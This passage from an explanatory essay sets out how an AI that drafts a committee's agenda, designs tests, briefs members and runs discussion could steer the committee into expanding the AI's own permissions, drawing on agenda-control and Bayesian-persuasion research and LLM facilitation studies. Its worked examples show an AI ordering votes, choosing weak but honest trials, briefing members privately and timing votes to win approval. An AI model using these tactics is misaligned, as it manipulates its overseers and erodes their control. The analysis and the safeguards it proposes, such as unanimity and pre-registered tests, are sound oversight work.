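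The model assumes a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what everyone will accept. A real committee might turn down 8, let the permissions lapse for a week and wait for a better offer. But if losing the AI's work for a week would hurt, the members may not want to wait.

### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott came to study agenda power partly because they belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members had strong and conflicting opinions about these, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

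Nobody can vote on several hundred fleets one by one, so an agenda has to break the choice into a series of questions, each of which eliminates a large group of options.

A series of questions like this can lead a group to reject an option that would beat every other in a two-way vote. Suppose a committee with different opinions from Ana's has four options: full expansion, a trial expansion under outside audit, the current permissions, and a pause for an audit. Two members favour full expansion, one favours the audited trial and two favour the current permissions. All five see the options as a line running from permissive to strict, so the audited trial, as the middle member's favourite, would beat each of the others. The AI first asks whether to pay for outside auditors. If members answer according to their favourite option, four of them say no. That eliminates both the trial and the pause,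 leaving the committee to choose between full expansion and the current permissions. Asking about the budget first looks like routine administration, and the AI can do it without saying anything about the merits of a trial.

Plott and Levine concluded that it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but only "within a range of circumstances", and said that nobody yet knew how wide that range was. An AI that drafts a committee's agenda is in much the same position as they were at the flying club. It can choose the questions and may have a stake in the result, particularly when the committee is deciding on the AI's own permissions.

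The order of votes can affect the results even when the questions are separate and any combination of answers is possible. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) reports an experiment in which groups of three voted on three proposals, one after another. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two. If everyone cared only about points, all three proposals would fail 2–1. But people supported one another's proposals in the hope that the favour would be returned, and this helped the proposals that came early. Someone whose proposal comes last has to rely on gratitude, since the others have nothing left to gain by supporting it.

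In some groups, the chair's only special power was to set the order of the votes. Most chairs used it for their own benefit. Members who lost out supported the chair's proposal less often, but chairs still gained from the manipulation, perhaps partly because they returned support more often than other members did. Controlling the order benefited chairs most when everyone could see how each person had voted. Recorded votes make members accountable, but they also let a chair see who has been helpful.

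### Writing the next motion after each vote

Much of the older theory assumes that someone fixes the agenda before the voting starts. An AI could instead wait for the result of each vote and draft the next motion in seconds. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) worked out how much this flexibility helps the agenda setter when the members look ahead perfectly and the agenda setter cannot commit to a plan.

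In their model, the agenda setter makes one proposal per round. If a majority prefers it to the current default, it becomes the new default, and the default after the last round takes effect. The agenda setter gets its favourite option from any starting point if there are enough rounds and the options meet a condition they call manipulability, which requires that for every option except the agenda setter's favourite, there is another that both the agenda setter and a majority prefer. With a finite list of options and no ties, one round fewer than the number of options is enough. If the condition fails, there are starting points from which the agenda setter cannot get its favourite.

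Ana's committee meets the condition if the AI ranks expansion first, the current permissions second and the pause last. Suppose the AI is already paused, the pause will continue unless the committee ends it, and there is time for two votes. The AI first proposes restoring the permissions it had before the pause. The members realise that if they agree, it will propose expansion next, which will beat the old permissions 3–2. If they refuse, it will propose the old permissions again, which will beat the pause 4–1. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between expansion and the old permissions. Carla and Dan like the old permissions best, so they vote against restoring them now in order to get them in the second vote. Eve likes the pause best, but she votes to end it because she prefers expansion to the old permissions. The AI gets expansion even though every member has reasoned correctly.

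How much the AI could gain depends on the number of votes. With time for only one, it could at most get its old permissions back. If it could keep making proposals for as long as they passed, with no deadline, it would get nothing. Members would know that restoring the old permissions would lead to expansion, which a majority likes less than the pause, so they would vote against restoring them. Ali and colleagues conclude that an agenda setter does best with several rounds and a deadline, which makes the last offer final, and may benefit from inventing a reason for a deadline.

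Adding subjects to the negotiation also helps the agenda setter. On a single scale like the one from 0 to 10, further rounds wouldn't take the AI beyond 8. But when a decision has three or more dimensions and members prefer points closer to their ideals, the condition for control almost always holds. An AI that could make no more progress on permissions alone could propose settling them together with the audit hours and the computing budget, even if it was already content with those two.

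It gets easier still if the agenda setter has something to hand out. Suppose the members are heads of departments, each of whom has 20 hours a week of the AI's time, and the AI wants all 100 hours for a project of its own. Three proposals can take almost everything:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eve | AI's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| After vote 1 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 37 |
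| After vote 2 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| After vote 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 94 |

Each time, a majority gets a little more than it had before. These members are short-sighted, but Ali and colleagues prove that looking ahead would not protect them. In problems like this one, the agenda setter can get everything in three rounds under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. If the rule required four of five votes, five rounds would be enough. The result does not apply if all five votes are required, because every member then has a veto.

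These theorems assume that people know one another's preferences and reason flawlessly, so they are better evidence that reasoning well won't protect a committee than that an AI would end up with all 100 hours. Ali and colleagues also leave open what happens when voters form blocs. If Carla, Dan and Eve agreed to reject anything that made one of them worse off, the AI would lose the first vote on a proposal to take hours from any of them.

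### What limits an agenda setter

A committee with a Condorcet winner is much safer, provided that the winner is on the agenda and the members look ahead. Theorists have known since the 1970s that strategic members will then choose the winner under any fixed sequence of two-way majority votes, as Anesi and Yu (2025) recount in *No Way Out*. Being on the agenda matters a lot. On the scale of permissions, the median member's ideal of 4 was a Condorcet winner, but the AI got 8 because nobody had the chance to vote for 4.

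Anesi and Yu identify a drawback of making a committee's choices immune to changes in the agenda. They consider a committee that chooses a policy repeatedly and learns about each policy only by trying it. They prove that if no change of agenda could ever alter the committee's choices, outside interests have nothing to lose by pushing their favourite policy, because forcing it through once can never reduce the number of times the committee adopts it in the long run.

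For example, suppose the sales department wants the AI's permissions expanded because faster releases bring in customers. Without the department's influence, the committee would choose a pause this quarter and then, after seeing the audit, an expansion in each of the next two. The sales department persuades the committee to expand now instead. This could backfire if the trial led the members to return to the current permissions and keep them.

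But suppose the committee always has a Condorcet winner and always picks it. The pause was the winner at the start, so it beat the current permissions. The members have learned nothing about either of those options from trying expansion, so the pause still beats the current permissions, and next quarter's choice must be expansion or the pause. If it is the pause, the committee will have tried expansion and the pause once each, as it would have without the sales department, and it will choose expansion in the third quarter as before. Either way, the sales department gets at least two quarters of expansion.

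Anesi and Yu give an example with cycles in which forcing a policy through backfires. An interest group forces its policy through in the first period, and the committee then abandons it for good. Had the group not done so, the committee would have adopted that policy in every period from the second onwards.

Anesi and Yu call a committee prone to capture if pushing a policy can never backfire like this and always makes the committee adopt it more often. They conclude that every committee of the kind they study is either open to agenda manipulation or prone to capture. The term "prone to capture" overstates the result, because the theorem is about whether pressure helps a group that can apply it, and doesn't show that a committee with a clear majority favourite is any easier to pressure. The theorem would be a poor reason to want cycles. But a committee that has made itself immune to agenda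 manipulation still has to worry about the sales department, and about an AI that helps the sales department make its case.

A straw vote, an informal show of preferences before the real voting, gives members information they need to look ahead. On the committee that voted on auditors first, a show of hands on all four options would have revealed that only one member favoured the trial but that everyone else ranked it above the option they feared most. If that member's second choice was the current permissions, the two supporters of full expansion would see that refusing auditors would leave them with the current permissions, while voting for auditors could get them the trial. However, the AI also learns from a straw vote what the members want, and it can use that if it hasn't yet settled the order of the votes. It would be safer to fix the agenda before holding a straw vote, and an AI that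 also runs the discussion shouldn't decide whether to hold one.

Letting members amend proposals greatly weakens a take-it-or-leave-it proposer. When the AI proposes 8, anyone can move to replace it with 4, and 4 then beats both the AI's proposal and the default. Amendments are a less reliable check when the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the AI asks Ana's committee to choose between expansion and the current permissions, and Carla moves to replace expansion with a pause. If everyone votes sincerely, the pause beats expansion and then loses to the current permissions, as Carla wanted. If Eve anticipates this, she votes against the pause, her own favourite, and expansion wins. Amendments give Carla and Eve some of the AI's power, but the result still depends on which motions people make and who best anticipates the later votes.

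Members can also add only options they have thought of. Eve might win over Ana and Ben by proposing a two-week pause that ends before the next release, but she would need to know that outside engineers could complete an audit in two weeks. If the briefing doesn't include this, she may have to ask the AI.

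## Choosing which true evidence the committee sees

Committee members can't read all the information the AI has, and some of what they need to know is still unknown. Whoever decides which tests to run and whom to show the results can therefore change what the members believe without misreporting anything. Economists call this information design.

### An honest test that doubles the approvals

Suppose for now that a single member decides whether to expand the AI's permissions. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that expansion is safe, and will approve it if her estimate reaches 50 percent. Without further evidence, she refuses. If a test could settle the question, she would approve 30 percent of the time.

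The AI wants approval whatever the truth is. It knows that an unsafe expansion can go wrong in two ways. Four times in seven it would cause a crash within a day, and three times in seven it would slowly corrupt data over several weeks. So the AI proposes a one-day trial. A safe expansion always passes, and an unsafe one passes three times in seven. In 100 decisions like this one, the results would be:

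| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the expansions that pass are safe, which is just enough for her to approve. She therefore approves 60 percent of the time. She knows exactly how the trial works and that the AI chose it to win her approval, and she sees the true result.

In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report everything the investigation finds. The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent, yet convicts 60 percent of all defendants.

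This works because the rules of probability constrain only the average of the beliefs she might hold after the trial. That average must equal the 30 percent she started with, and it does (0.6 × 50 percent + 0.4 × 0 percent = 30 percent). The AI can't raise the average, but it can choose a test that sets the possible beliefs behind it. A bad result lowers her belief to zero, which loses the AI no approvals because she would have refused anyway, and a good result raises it only to the 50 percent she needs to approve. No test could win her approval more than 60 percent of the time, because if she approved more often, with a belief of at least 50 percent each time, the average would exceed 30 percent.

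If she counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the trial does not help her. Refusing every time would make her right in 70 cases out of 100. With the trial she is right in the 40 cases that fail and the 30 safe ones that pass, which is also 70. A trial lasting several weeks would make her right every time.

A stricter member gets better evidence. If she had to be 90 percent confident that an expansion was safe, the AI would need a trial that passed only one unsafe expansion in 21, and it would get her approval a third of the time. If she needed only 25 percent confidence, the AI would do best to propose no trial.

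Susser and colleagues argued that people can adjust for an influence once they know about it. This member has adjusted for it correctly, but the AI still wins twice as often as it would if she knew the truth. Questioning the choice of a one-day trial would help her more than checking its results.

### Three members and the whole truth

Insisting on seeing all the evidence can backfire for a committee, although it would have worked for the single member.

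Suppose three members run the payments, hosting and support departments. Expansion will save work in two of the departments and cause a long outage in the third, and each department is equally likely to be the unlucky one. Rejecting the expansion gives everybody 0. Approving it gives these payoffs:

| Member | Outage in payments | Outage in hosting | Outage in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of payments | −3 | 1 | 1 |
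| Head of hosting | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Head of support | 1 | 1 | −3 |

If the members don't know where the outage will be, each expects (1 + 1 − 3) ÷ 3 = −1/3 from approval, and all three vote to reject. If the AI tells them the whole truth, that the outage will hit hosting, the heads of payments and support each gain 1 by approving, and they outvote the head of hosting. The same happens wherever the outage will be, so a fully informed committee always approves. Over many such decisions, each member loses an average of 1/3 per decision compared with not knowing where the outage will be.

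None of them has made a mistake. Two members learn from the information that somebody else will bear the loss, and majority rule lets them act on it. Under unanimity, the same disclosure blocks approval, because the member who is about to lose 3 refuses. No public evidence could produce a unanimous vote for approval here. Whatever the three believe after seeing the same evidence, their expected payoffs add up to −1, so at least one of them expects to lose.

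*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) begins with nearly the opposite case. In each of three possible states, one voter gains 1.1 from a proposal and the other two lose 1 each. If the voters know the state, two of the three reject the proposal. But a politician can design a public experiment that rules out one state and reveals nothing more. If it rules out the state in which the third voter would gain, the first two each see an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, and they approve. The proposal always passes, and every voter loses 0.3 on average. Full disclosure would have protected these voters, but it hurts the three department heads. So to judge whether a briefing is safe, the committee has to look at who gains and who loses as well as how much the briefing discloses.

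### Winning different majorities with different reports

Members can lose out even when they would all agree once they knew the facts. Suppose that out of 100 decisions about expansion, expanding would be safe in 20, cause an outage in 40 and leak customers' data in 40. The heads of security, operations and finance each gain 1 if expansion is safe, and all want to reject it otherwise. The head of security loses 9 from a leak, the head of operations loses 9 from an outage, and every other loss is 1.

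The AI designs a study with three possible findings. Out of 100 cases, the study rules out a leak in 20 (10 safe cases and 10 outages), rules out an outage in another 20 (10 safe cases and 10 leaks), and reports that expansion is unsafe in the remaining 60. When the study rules out a leak, the heads of security and finance face even odds of gaining or losing 1 point, so they are just willing to approve. When it rules out an outage, the same is true of the heads of operations and finance. The committee approves in 40 of the 100 cases, and half of those approvals are mistakes. Over the 100 decisions, the head of finance breaks even, while the heads of security and operations each lose 80 points.

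If approval required all three votes, the AI's best option would be a study that led to approval in 24 cases (the 20 safe ones, two outages and two leaks). Mistakes would fall from 20 to 4. The heads of security and operations would break even, and the head of finance would gain 16.

Alonso and Câmara prove that this pattern holds generally when the persuader designs public evidence and wants approval regardless of the facts. If approval must be unanimous, no voter is worse off on average with the evidence than without it. If a proposal needs only *k* votes, at most *k* − 1 voters can be better off on average. If *k* voters were better off, the persuader could make the evidence less informative, keep those *k* votes and win more often. On a committee of five with majority rule, at least three members therefore gain nothing from the AI's evidence, and they may be worse off. This can happen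 even when all the voters rank the possible states in the same order and would agree on the decision if they knew the truth.

The usual argument for a supermajority is that it makes a bad proposal harder to pass. Alonso and Câmara add that it forces the persuader to supply better evidence. If voters rank the states in the same order and would agree if fully informed, each voter does at least as well under unanimity as under any lower threshold. If they would disagree even when fully informed, unanimity may block too much for some of them.

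Members could try to get the same benefit by promising to reject anything that comes without a full investigation. But a fairly good study may persuade three of the five, who would then rather approve than keep their promise. The other two would struggle to prove that the study wasn't thorough enough. A voting threshold is easier to enforce because anyone can count votes.

### The strictest member

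When approval must be unanimous, the AI's chance of winning it depends heavily on the member who is hardest to convince. In the earlier example, the expansion has a 30 percent chance of being safe. If three members share that estimate but require chances of 50, 60 and 75 percent before they approve, the AI could win 60 percent of the time when one vote is enough (0.3 ÷ 0.5), 50 percent when two are needed (0.3 ÷ 0.6), and 40 percent when all three are needed (0.3 ÷ 0.75).

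Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, show that when a project is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, the persuader does exactly as well as if the strictest member were deciding alone. That member is left indifferent, and the more lenient members benefit from her strictness. So adding members to a committee that must be unanimous improves the evidence only if a new member is stricter than all the existing ones.

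The results are less obvious when members care about different but related aspects of a project and each sees evidence only about her own. In one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, three members each gain 1 if their aspect is good and lose 41, 40 or 39 if it is bad. The persuader does best by telling the strictest member the whole truth about her aspect. It still recommends approval to the other two about 61 and 64 percent of the time when their aspects are bad. They approve because they know the strictest member would veto a project that was bad for her, and a project that is good for her is probably good for them too.

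An AI might be completely open with the committee's toughest member so that it could be less open with the others. They could see how well informed she was and wrongly conclude that their own briefings were just as good.

### Telling members different things

If approval doesn't have to be unanimous, briefing members separately gives the AI more power. Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, give an example with seven voters, four of whom must approve. Each of three equally likely states favours a different pair of voters, who gain half a point from approval, while the other two pairs lose a point each. The seventh voter always gains.

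The persuader privately recommends approval to the pair who would gain, the seventh voter, and one of the four losers chosen at random. A voter in one of the pairs always gets this recommendation when approval is good for her, and gets it a quarter of the time in each of the other two states. When she gets it, she is therefore two-thirds sure that she will gain. Her expected payoff from approving is 2/3 × 1/2 − 1/3 × 1 = 0, so she is just willing to approve, and four people approve every time.

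No public report could win that vote. To get four votes, it would have to persuade voters from at least two pairs at the same time. Each pair would have to be two-thirds sure of a different state, and those probabilities would add up to more than one.

The private scheme would fail if the voters compared messages before voting. They would notice that both members of one pair had received the recommendation and work out which state they were in. The fourth supporter would then have no reason to approve. Sending every individual briefing to the whole committee would have the same effect.

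Bardhi and Guo go further by considering members who think about when their own vote would matter. Suppose a committee of five needs three votes, and the AI almost always tells all five privately to approve, whatever the facts. On rare occasions, when approval is good for everyone, it tells only three. A member who hears "approve" reasons that her vote can change the result only if exactly two others approve, and that this hardly ever happens unless approval is good. So she approves, as do the others, and the AI gets approval nearly every time.

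A member who asked only whether the expansion was likely to be safe would learn almost nothing from the recommendation and would vote no. The result is better evidence of what is mathematically possible than of how real committees behave. It also fails under unanimity. Each vote then matters only when everyone else approves, so the AI has to make approval worthwhile in that case. Bardhi and Guo recommend unanimity when a persuader can speak to members privately and use evidence about every aspect of a project. They find that, under lower thresholds, members do better if each receives evidence only about her own aspect.

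In *Discriminatory Persuasion*, Chan, Li and Wang (2015) consider members who differ only in how hard they are to convince. They explain that the best private scheme makes each member part of several possible winning coalitions, and her message doesn't tell her which one she is in.

The best private scheme is also easier to compute than the best public one. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in another paper called *Persuading Voters*, give an efficient method for finding the best private scheme. They also show that no efficient method for public messages can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best result unless P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. But a committee of five can cast only 32 combinations of yes and no votes, so an AI could probably find the best public message too.

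### Getting one member to convince the next

These models assume that members take in evidence without effort, but a 200-page technical report takes days to read. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) shows how a project's sponsor can exploit this by choosing who gets the report and when.

For example, suppose two members must both approve a project that will bring each of them either a gain of 1 or a loss of 1. A member who reads the report learns which she will get, but uses time worth 0.1 to her. The first member has a 45 percent chance of gaining, the second has a 40 percent chance, and the chance that both will gain is 30 percent. If neither reads the report, both refuse. If both read it, the project passes 30 percent of the time.

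The sponsor does better by giving the report only to the first member, who reads it and approves the project 45 percent of the time. The second member reasons that, if the project is good for her colleague, there is a 30 ÷ 45, or two in three, chance that it is good for her too. That is enough for her to approve without reading anything. The project passes 45 percent of the time, and in a third of those cases the second member loses.

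She would have read the report if she could, because after her colleague's approval, reading it would give her an expected 0.57, compared with 0.33 for approving it unread. *Consensus building* calls the sponsor an information gatekeeper for this reason, and uses the term persuasion cascade for a sequence in which one member's support wins over the next. The sponsor may also benefit from keeping members unsure whether their colleagues have already given their support.

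Bardhi and Guo find that when the committee must be unanimous, the order in which the persuader approaches members makes no difference and an extra member never helps the persuader. Caillaud and Tirole reach different conclusions because they assume that reading takes effort. A very doubtful member may then not bother to open the report, but adding a more open-minded colleague who reads it and approves can win the doubter over. This assumption seems more realistic for an AI that writes long reports for busy people.

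### Advice with nothing to back it up

In the cases so far, members could rely on the evidence because the persuader couldn't alter the results. An adviser may also tell the committee what it knows without proof. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that nobody can verify and that the sender loses nothing by sending. A biased adviser's cheap talk is often of little use, since the adviser would say whatever got the result it wanted.

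With several voters, however, the adviser may have no reason to lie. When the AI tells the three department heads that the outage will hit hosting, two of them approve. Two would also approve if it named payments or support. The AI therefore loses nothing by telling the truth, and the members can reasonably believe it. Each member is still worse off on average than if the AI had said nothing.

Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, shows that an expert can lower every voter's expected welfare in this way under a broad class of voting rules. Any voting rule that allows majority preferences to run in a circle, the same instability that lets an agenda setter choose the winner, also allows an expert to persuade voters to their own detriment. In *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, Schnakenberg adds that an expert can persuade voters even when all or most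 of them would do better with no advice, and considers how an institution could prevent this while keeping the advice that helps.

Honesty doesn't solve this problem, because the AI gave the department heads an honest and complete account of the outage. The committee could protect itself by requiring unanimity, or by agreeing before the briefing that whoever benefits from expansion must compensate the department that suffers the outage. In this case the two winners couldn't fully compensate the loser, since they gain only 2 between them and the loser needs 3, but that is a good reason to reject the project.

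### What the AI has to get right

Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuader commits to a test before knowing the result and can't hide or distort that result. If the AI could secretly run ten trials and report only the best one, a sensible committee member would give a passing result much less weight.

Persuasion by design can work even when the reporting system isn't perfectly trustworthy. *Persuasion via weak institutions* studies official reports that sometimes follow the announced method and sometimes contain whatever the leader wants, without the reader knowing which. Suppose that in the one-day trial there is one chance in five that the AI can report a pass regardless of the result, which would be deception. It can compensate by proposing a stricter trial, which an unsafe expansion passes only two times in seven. Overall, unsafe expansions still get a pass three times in seven, and the AI still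 wins 60 percent of the time. Its reports would become useless to it only if it could tamper with them more than three times in seven.

A well-run committee may supply the commitment itself by requiring the AI to register each test in advance, keep complete logs and publish every result. These rules stop the AI from hiding failures, but they also make a pass on the one-day trial believable enough to win the vote. To get the full benefit, the committee must also choose the tests, or at least be able to demand a longer one. The single member in the first example would lose little by doing this, because after a pass she is indifferent between approving and refusing.

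An AI that can't commit to a test might get help from someone else. Alonso and Câmara show that a politician who can choose freely among endorsers can do as well as one who can commit to a test, by privately showing the facts to one endorser who then advises the voters. The best endorser favors the proposal less than the politician does but more than the voters do. An AI that suggests which outside engineer should address the committee has a similar opportunity.

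The AI also has to know what the members want and believe. Passing the one-day trial raises the member's estimate that the expansion is safe to exactly 50 percent, so if she required 55 percent, she would refuse every time. If she had started at 20 percent instead of 30, a pass would bring her to only 37 percent. A cautious AI would leave some margin by choosing a trial that an unsafe expansion passes two times in seven. A pass would then bring her to 60 percent, and the AI would get approval half the time. This lowers its chance of approval by ten percentage points but protects it against a fair amount of error about what she believes and requires.

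*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how often defendants are guilty, and looks for investigations that work even in the worst case. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can persuade even a judge who is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that aversion. Committee members who keep their thresholds private therefore make persuasion harder, unless their past votes reveal those thresholds.

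Real members don't calculate probabilities exactly, either. *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion* (Duboscq and de Gournay, 2025) modifies the model to allow for receivers who don't always choose their best action, and cites earlier work on people who update their beliefs incorrectly or start from different ones. Such errors could help or hurt the AI. A member who forgot that unsafe expansions often pass too would approve after a pass on a much weaker trial, while one who distrusted anything the AI proposed might refuse even after a pass on a good one.

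Finally, members may have information of their own. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* (Ghosh, Postl and Roy, 2017) studies members who all want the same thing, each with a private clue about the right decision, and an expert who always favours one option. The expert never makes a lone decision-maker worse off, but always makes a committee of seven or more less likely to decide correctly. No committee larger than five does better than the best smaller one. A large committee can decide very well by combining its members' clues, so it has more to lose when a public message leads them to ignore those clues. *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers* (Jeong, 2018) finds that even an expert's unproven advice can have this effect on members who know the expert is biased. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2015) shows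 in theory and in an experiment that expert opinions can hurt a committee as well as help it.

### Assuming the worst about silence

A sceptical reader can counter an AI that leaves things out by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. Economists trace this argument to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, published around 1981.

Suppose the AI knows how many serious faults its changes caused last quarter, and every number from 0 to 4 is equally likely. The AI can prove the figure or withhold it, but can't lie about it, and it wants the members to think the number is low. If the members treated silence as uninformative, they would guess 2, the average, so an AI with 0 or 1 faults would disclose the figure. But then silence would imply 2, 3 or 4 faults, with an average of 3, so an AI with 2 faults would disclose as well. Silence would now imply 3 or 4, and an AI with 3 would disclose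 too. Economists call this process unraveling. At the end of it, only an AI with 4 faults has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the members can infer from silence that there were 4 faults.

The argument requires members to know that the AI has the figure. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody counted the faults. An AI that knows it caused 3 or 4 can then keep quiet and pass for one that has no data. Members who reason correctly will estimate about 2.4 faults when they see no figure. They are somewhat suspicious, since that is above 2, but their estimate is still well below the true number. They could fix this by asking the AI whether it has the figure, provided it answers honestly.

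The committee also can't infer the worst from silence if disclosure would reveal trade secrets or take weeks of work to document, because an AI with a decent record may then stay silent too. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure burdens advisers, adding another informed adviser can even leave the person they advise worse off.

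Committee members also can't be suspicious of every omission. A ten-page briefing drawn from millions of log entries leaves out nearly everything, and a committee that assumed the worst about each missing fact would never approve anything. An omission is informative only if members expected to see the missing fact. If the committee lists in advance the twelve figures that every briefing must contain, members will notice when one is missing, but an AI could still leave out another figure that nobody had thought to ask for.

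Being sceptical of the AI's silence also doesn't help when nobody ran the test. The AI that proposed a one-day trial has no results from a longer one to hide. The member already knows that the trial can't detect slow data corruption and has taken this into account.

For the three department heads, scepticism leads to the bad result. If the AI refuses to say where the outage will be, each can assume that it will hit her own department, and all three vote no. The AI therefore has good reason to tell them, and once it does, two approve.

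## Summarising, wording and running the discussion

An AI that words the options, decides who speaks next and condenses an hour of discussion into half a page of minutes can change the outcome without hiding anything. Someone has to do these jobs even when the committee's members have drawn up the options themselves, a rule fixes the order of the votes, and the AI has disclosed every result it has.

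Take the members who wanted the AI's permissions set at 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, with the current level at 2. After they have explained their views, the AI could truthfully write that four of the five would raise the level, or that four of the five would keep it at 6 or below. It could also truthfully write that their preferred levels average 4.6, although three of the five would vote for 4 over 4.6.

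Members who took part can check the summary against their memory of the meeting, but someone who was absent, or who rereads the minutes three weeks later, has much less to check it against.

### Dividing money between charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when an AI runs a short discussion about money. They put 879 participants (846 different people, as some took part twice) into groups of three and had them divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately split it again. Groups that ended closer to agreement had more say over where the money went.

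In the first study, with 204 participants, every discussion had an AI facilitator. Groups used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in random order, and each model had a short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second study, with 675 participants, used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. In one style, Gemini summarised what people had said. In the other, it looked for problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and asked a question when it found one. Both sets of instructions told it not to introduce ideas of its own.

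The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, discussion raised agreement by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. There wasn't much room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

The groups did agree on different amounts for some charities. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget when the questioner ran the discussion than when nobody did, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Parisi and colleagues suggest, from reading the transcripts, that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more serious by repeating them. That may be part of the reason, but the summariser should then have had a larger effect than the questioner, and its effect was smaller.

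The steering analysis was exploratory, since the researchers had designed the study to measure agreement. With nine charities and two facilitators, they could have found a difference in any of eighteen comparisons, although chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a thousand tries. A more serious problem is that the analysis compares only the final splits, because the people who discussed this charity with a facilitator may already have cared less about it, or may have had more appealing charities to choose from in that round. The study also had no human facilitator for comparison, and a person who kept repeating people's proposals might have shifted just as much money.

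Most participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But the transcripts show that the facilitators left the imbalance between talkative and quiet members about the same. Parisi and colleagues also report greater trust in the process under the same conditions that shifted the money, but their questionnaire had no question about trust, and people felt about equally satisfied and heard with or without a facilitator. It is safer to conclude that people liked the facilitators and didn't object to any steering.

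A committee that votes yes or no can't settle on a middle position as these groups could, so a shift of this size would change the outcome only in a close vote.

### Declaring agreement

In one discussion from the first study, three people were dividing money between two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. One had given the orphans 20 percent and another had given them nothing. Gemini restated both proposals, and the person who had started at 20 percent said zero would also be fine. Gemini then asked whether everyone was comfortable with zero or anyone wanted to argue for "a smaller symbolic percentage". It announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes after opening the discussion, with about two minutes left.

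All three people seemed happy with this, and Gemini had twice invited them to speak up for the orphans. But its wording made any share for the orphans sound like a token gesture, even though one of the three had started by giving them a fifth of the money.

In another discussion, a participant who had given one charity 70 percent asked whether the group was giving it 40 percent. Claude replied that the participant seemed to be moving towards a "more balanced split" and asked if that was right. The participant said yes. On the five-member committee, Dan might ask what a trial expansion would involve, and the AI might record that he was open to one. To correct the record, Dan would have to quibble with a note that is nearly right while everyone else is ready to move on.

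Deciding when to stop the discussion can also affect the result. Suppose four members are split evenly over expansion and the fifth keeps changing her mind. The discussion has four natural pauses, and at each one she is equally likely to lean either way, whatever she thought before. If the committee votes at a pause fixed in advance, expansion passes half the time. If the AI can tell which way she leans and calls the vote as soon as she favours expansion, expansion fails only if she leans against it at all four pauses, so it passes with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94 percent. Few people change their minds this freely, but an AI that chose when to call the vote would gain something from any wavering.

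### Whose point the group takes up

A facilitator can also influence which members' knowledge the group hears. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five people to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event, a problem they could solve reliably only by sharing what they knew. There were ten facts about each city, each counting as 1 if favourable and −1 if unfavourable. The best city scored 6 and its main rival 2, but each member saw only some of the facts, which made the rival look best to everyone.

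Some groups had no help, and some saw a reminder to share information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds. Neither kind of facilitator knew any of the facts.

| Help | Every member shared a fact | Group chose the best city | Best city scored highest on the facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Reminder | 44% | 21% | 48% |
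| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups, apparently because it drew in quiet members. It addressed a particular person in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for the human facilitators. But groups did not choose better, and chance could explain the differences in how often they picked the best city. With only about 70 groups of each kind, the results are compatible with the AI lowering that rate by as much as 23 points or raising it by as much as 7, compared with no help.

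Many groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but still chose the rival. Alsobay and colleagues found that these groups gave more weight to facts about the rival, perhaps because every member had started out preferring it. If a committee's members have already formed a view from the same early briefing, a fair discussion may come too late to change it.

The AI in this experiment had no favourite city and didn't know who knew what. An AI that had read the members' files could ask Ana about the week her team lost waiting for approvals, but not ask Eve about the fault her team caught. The experiment doesn't measure how much this selective prompting would change a vote.

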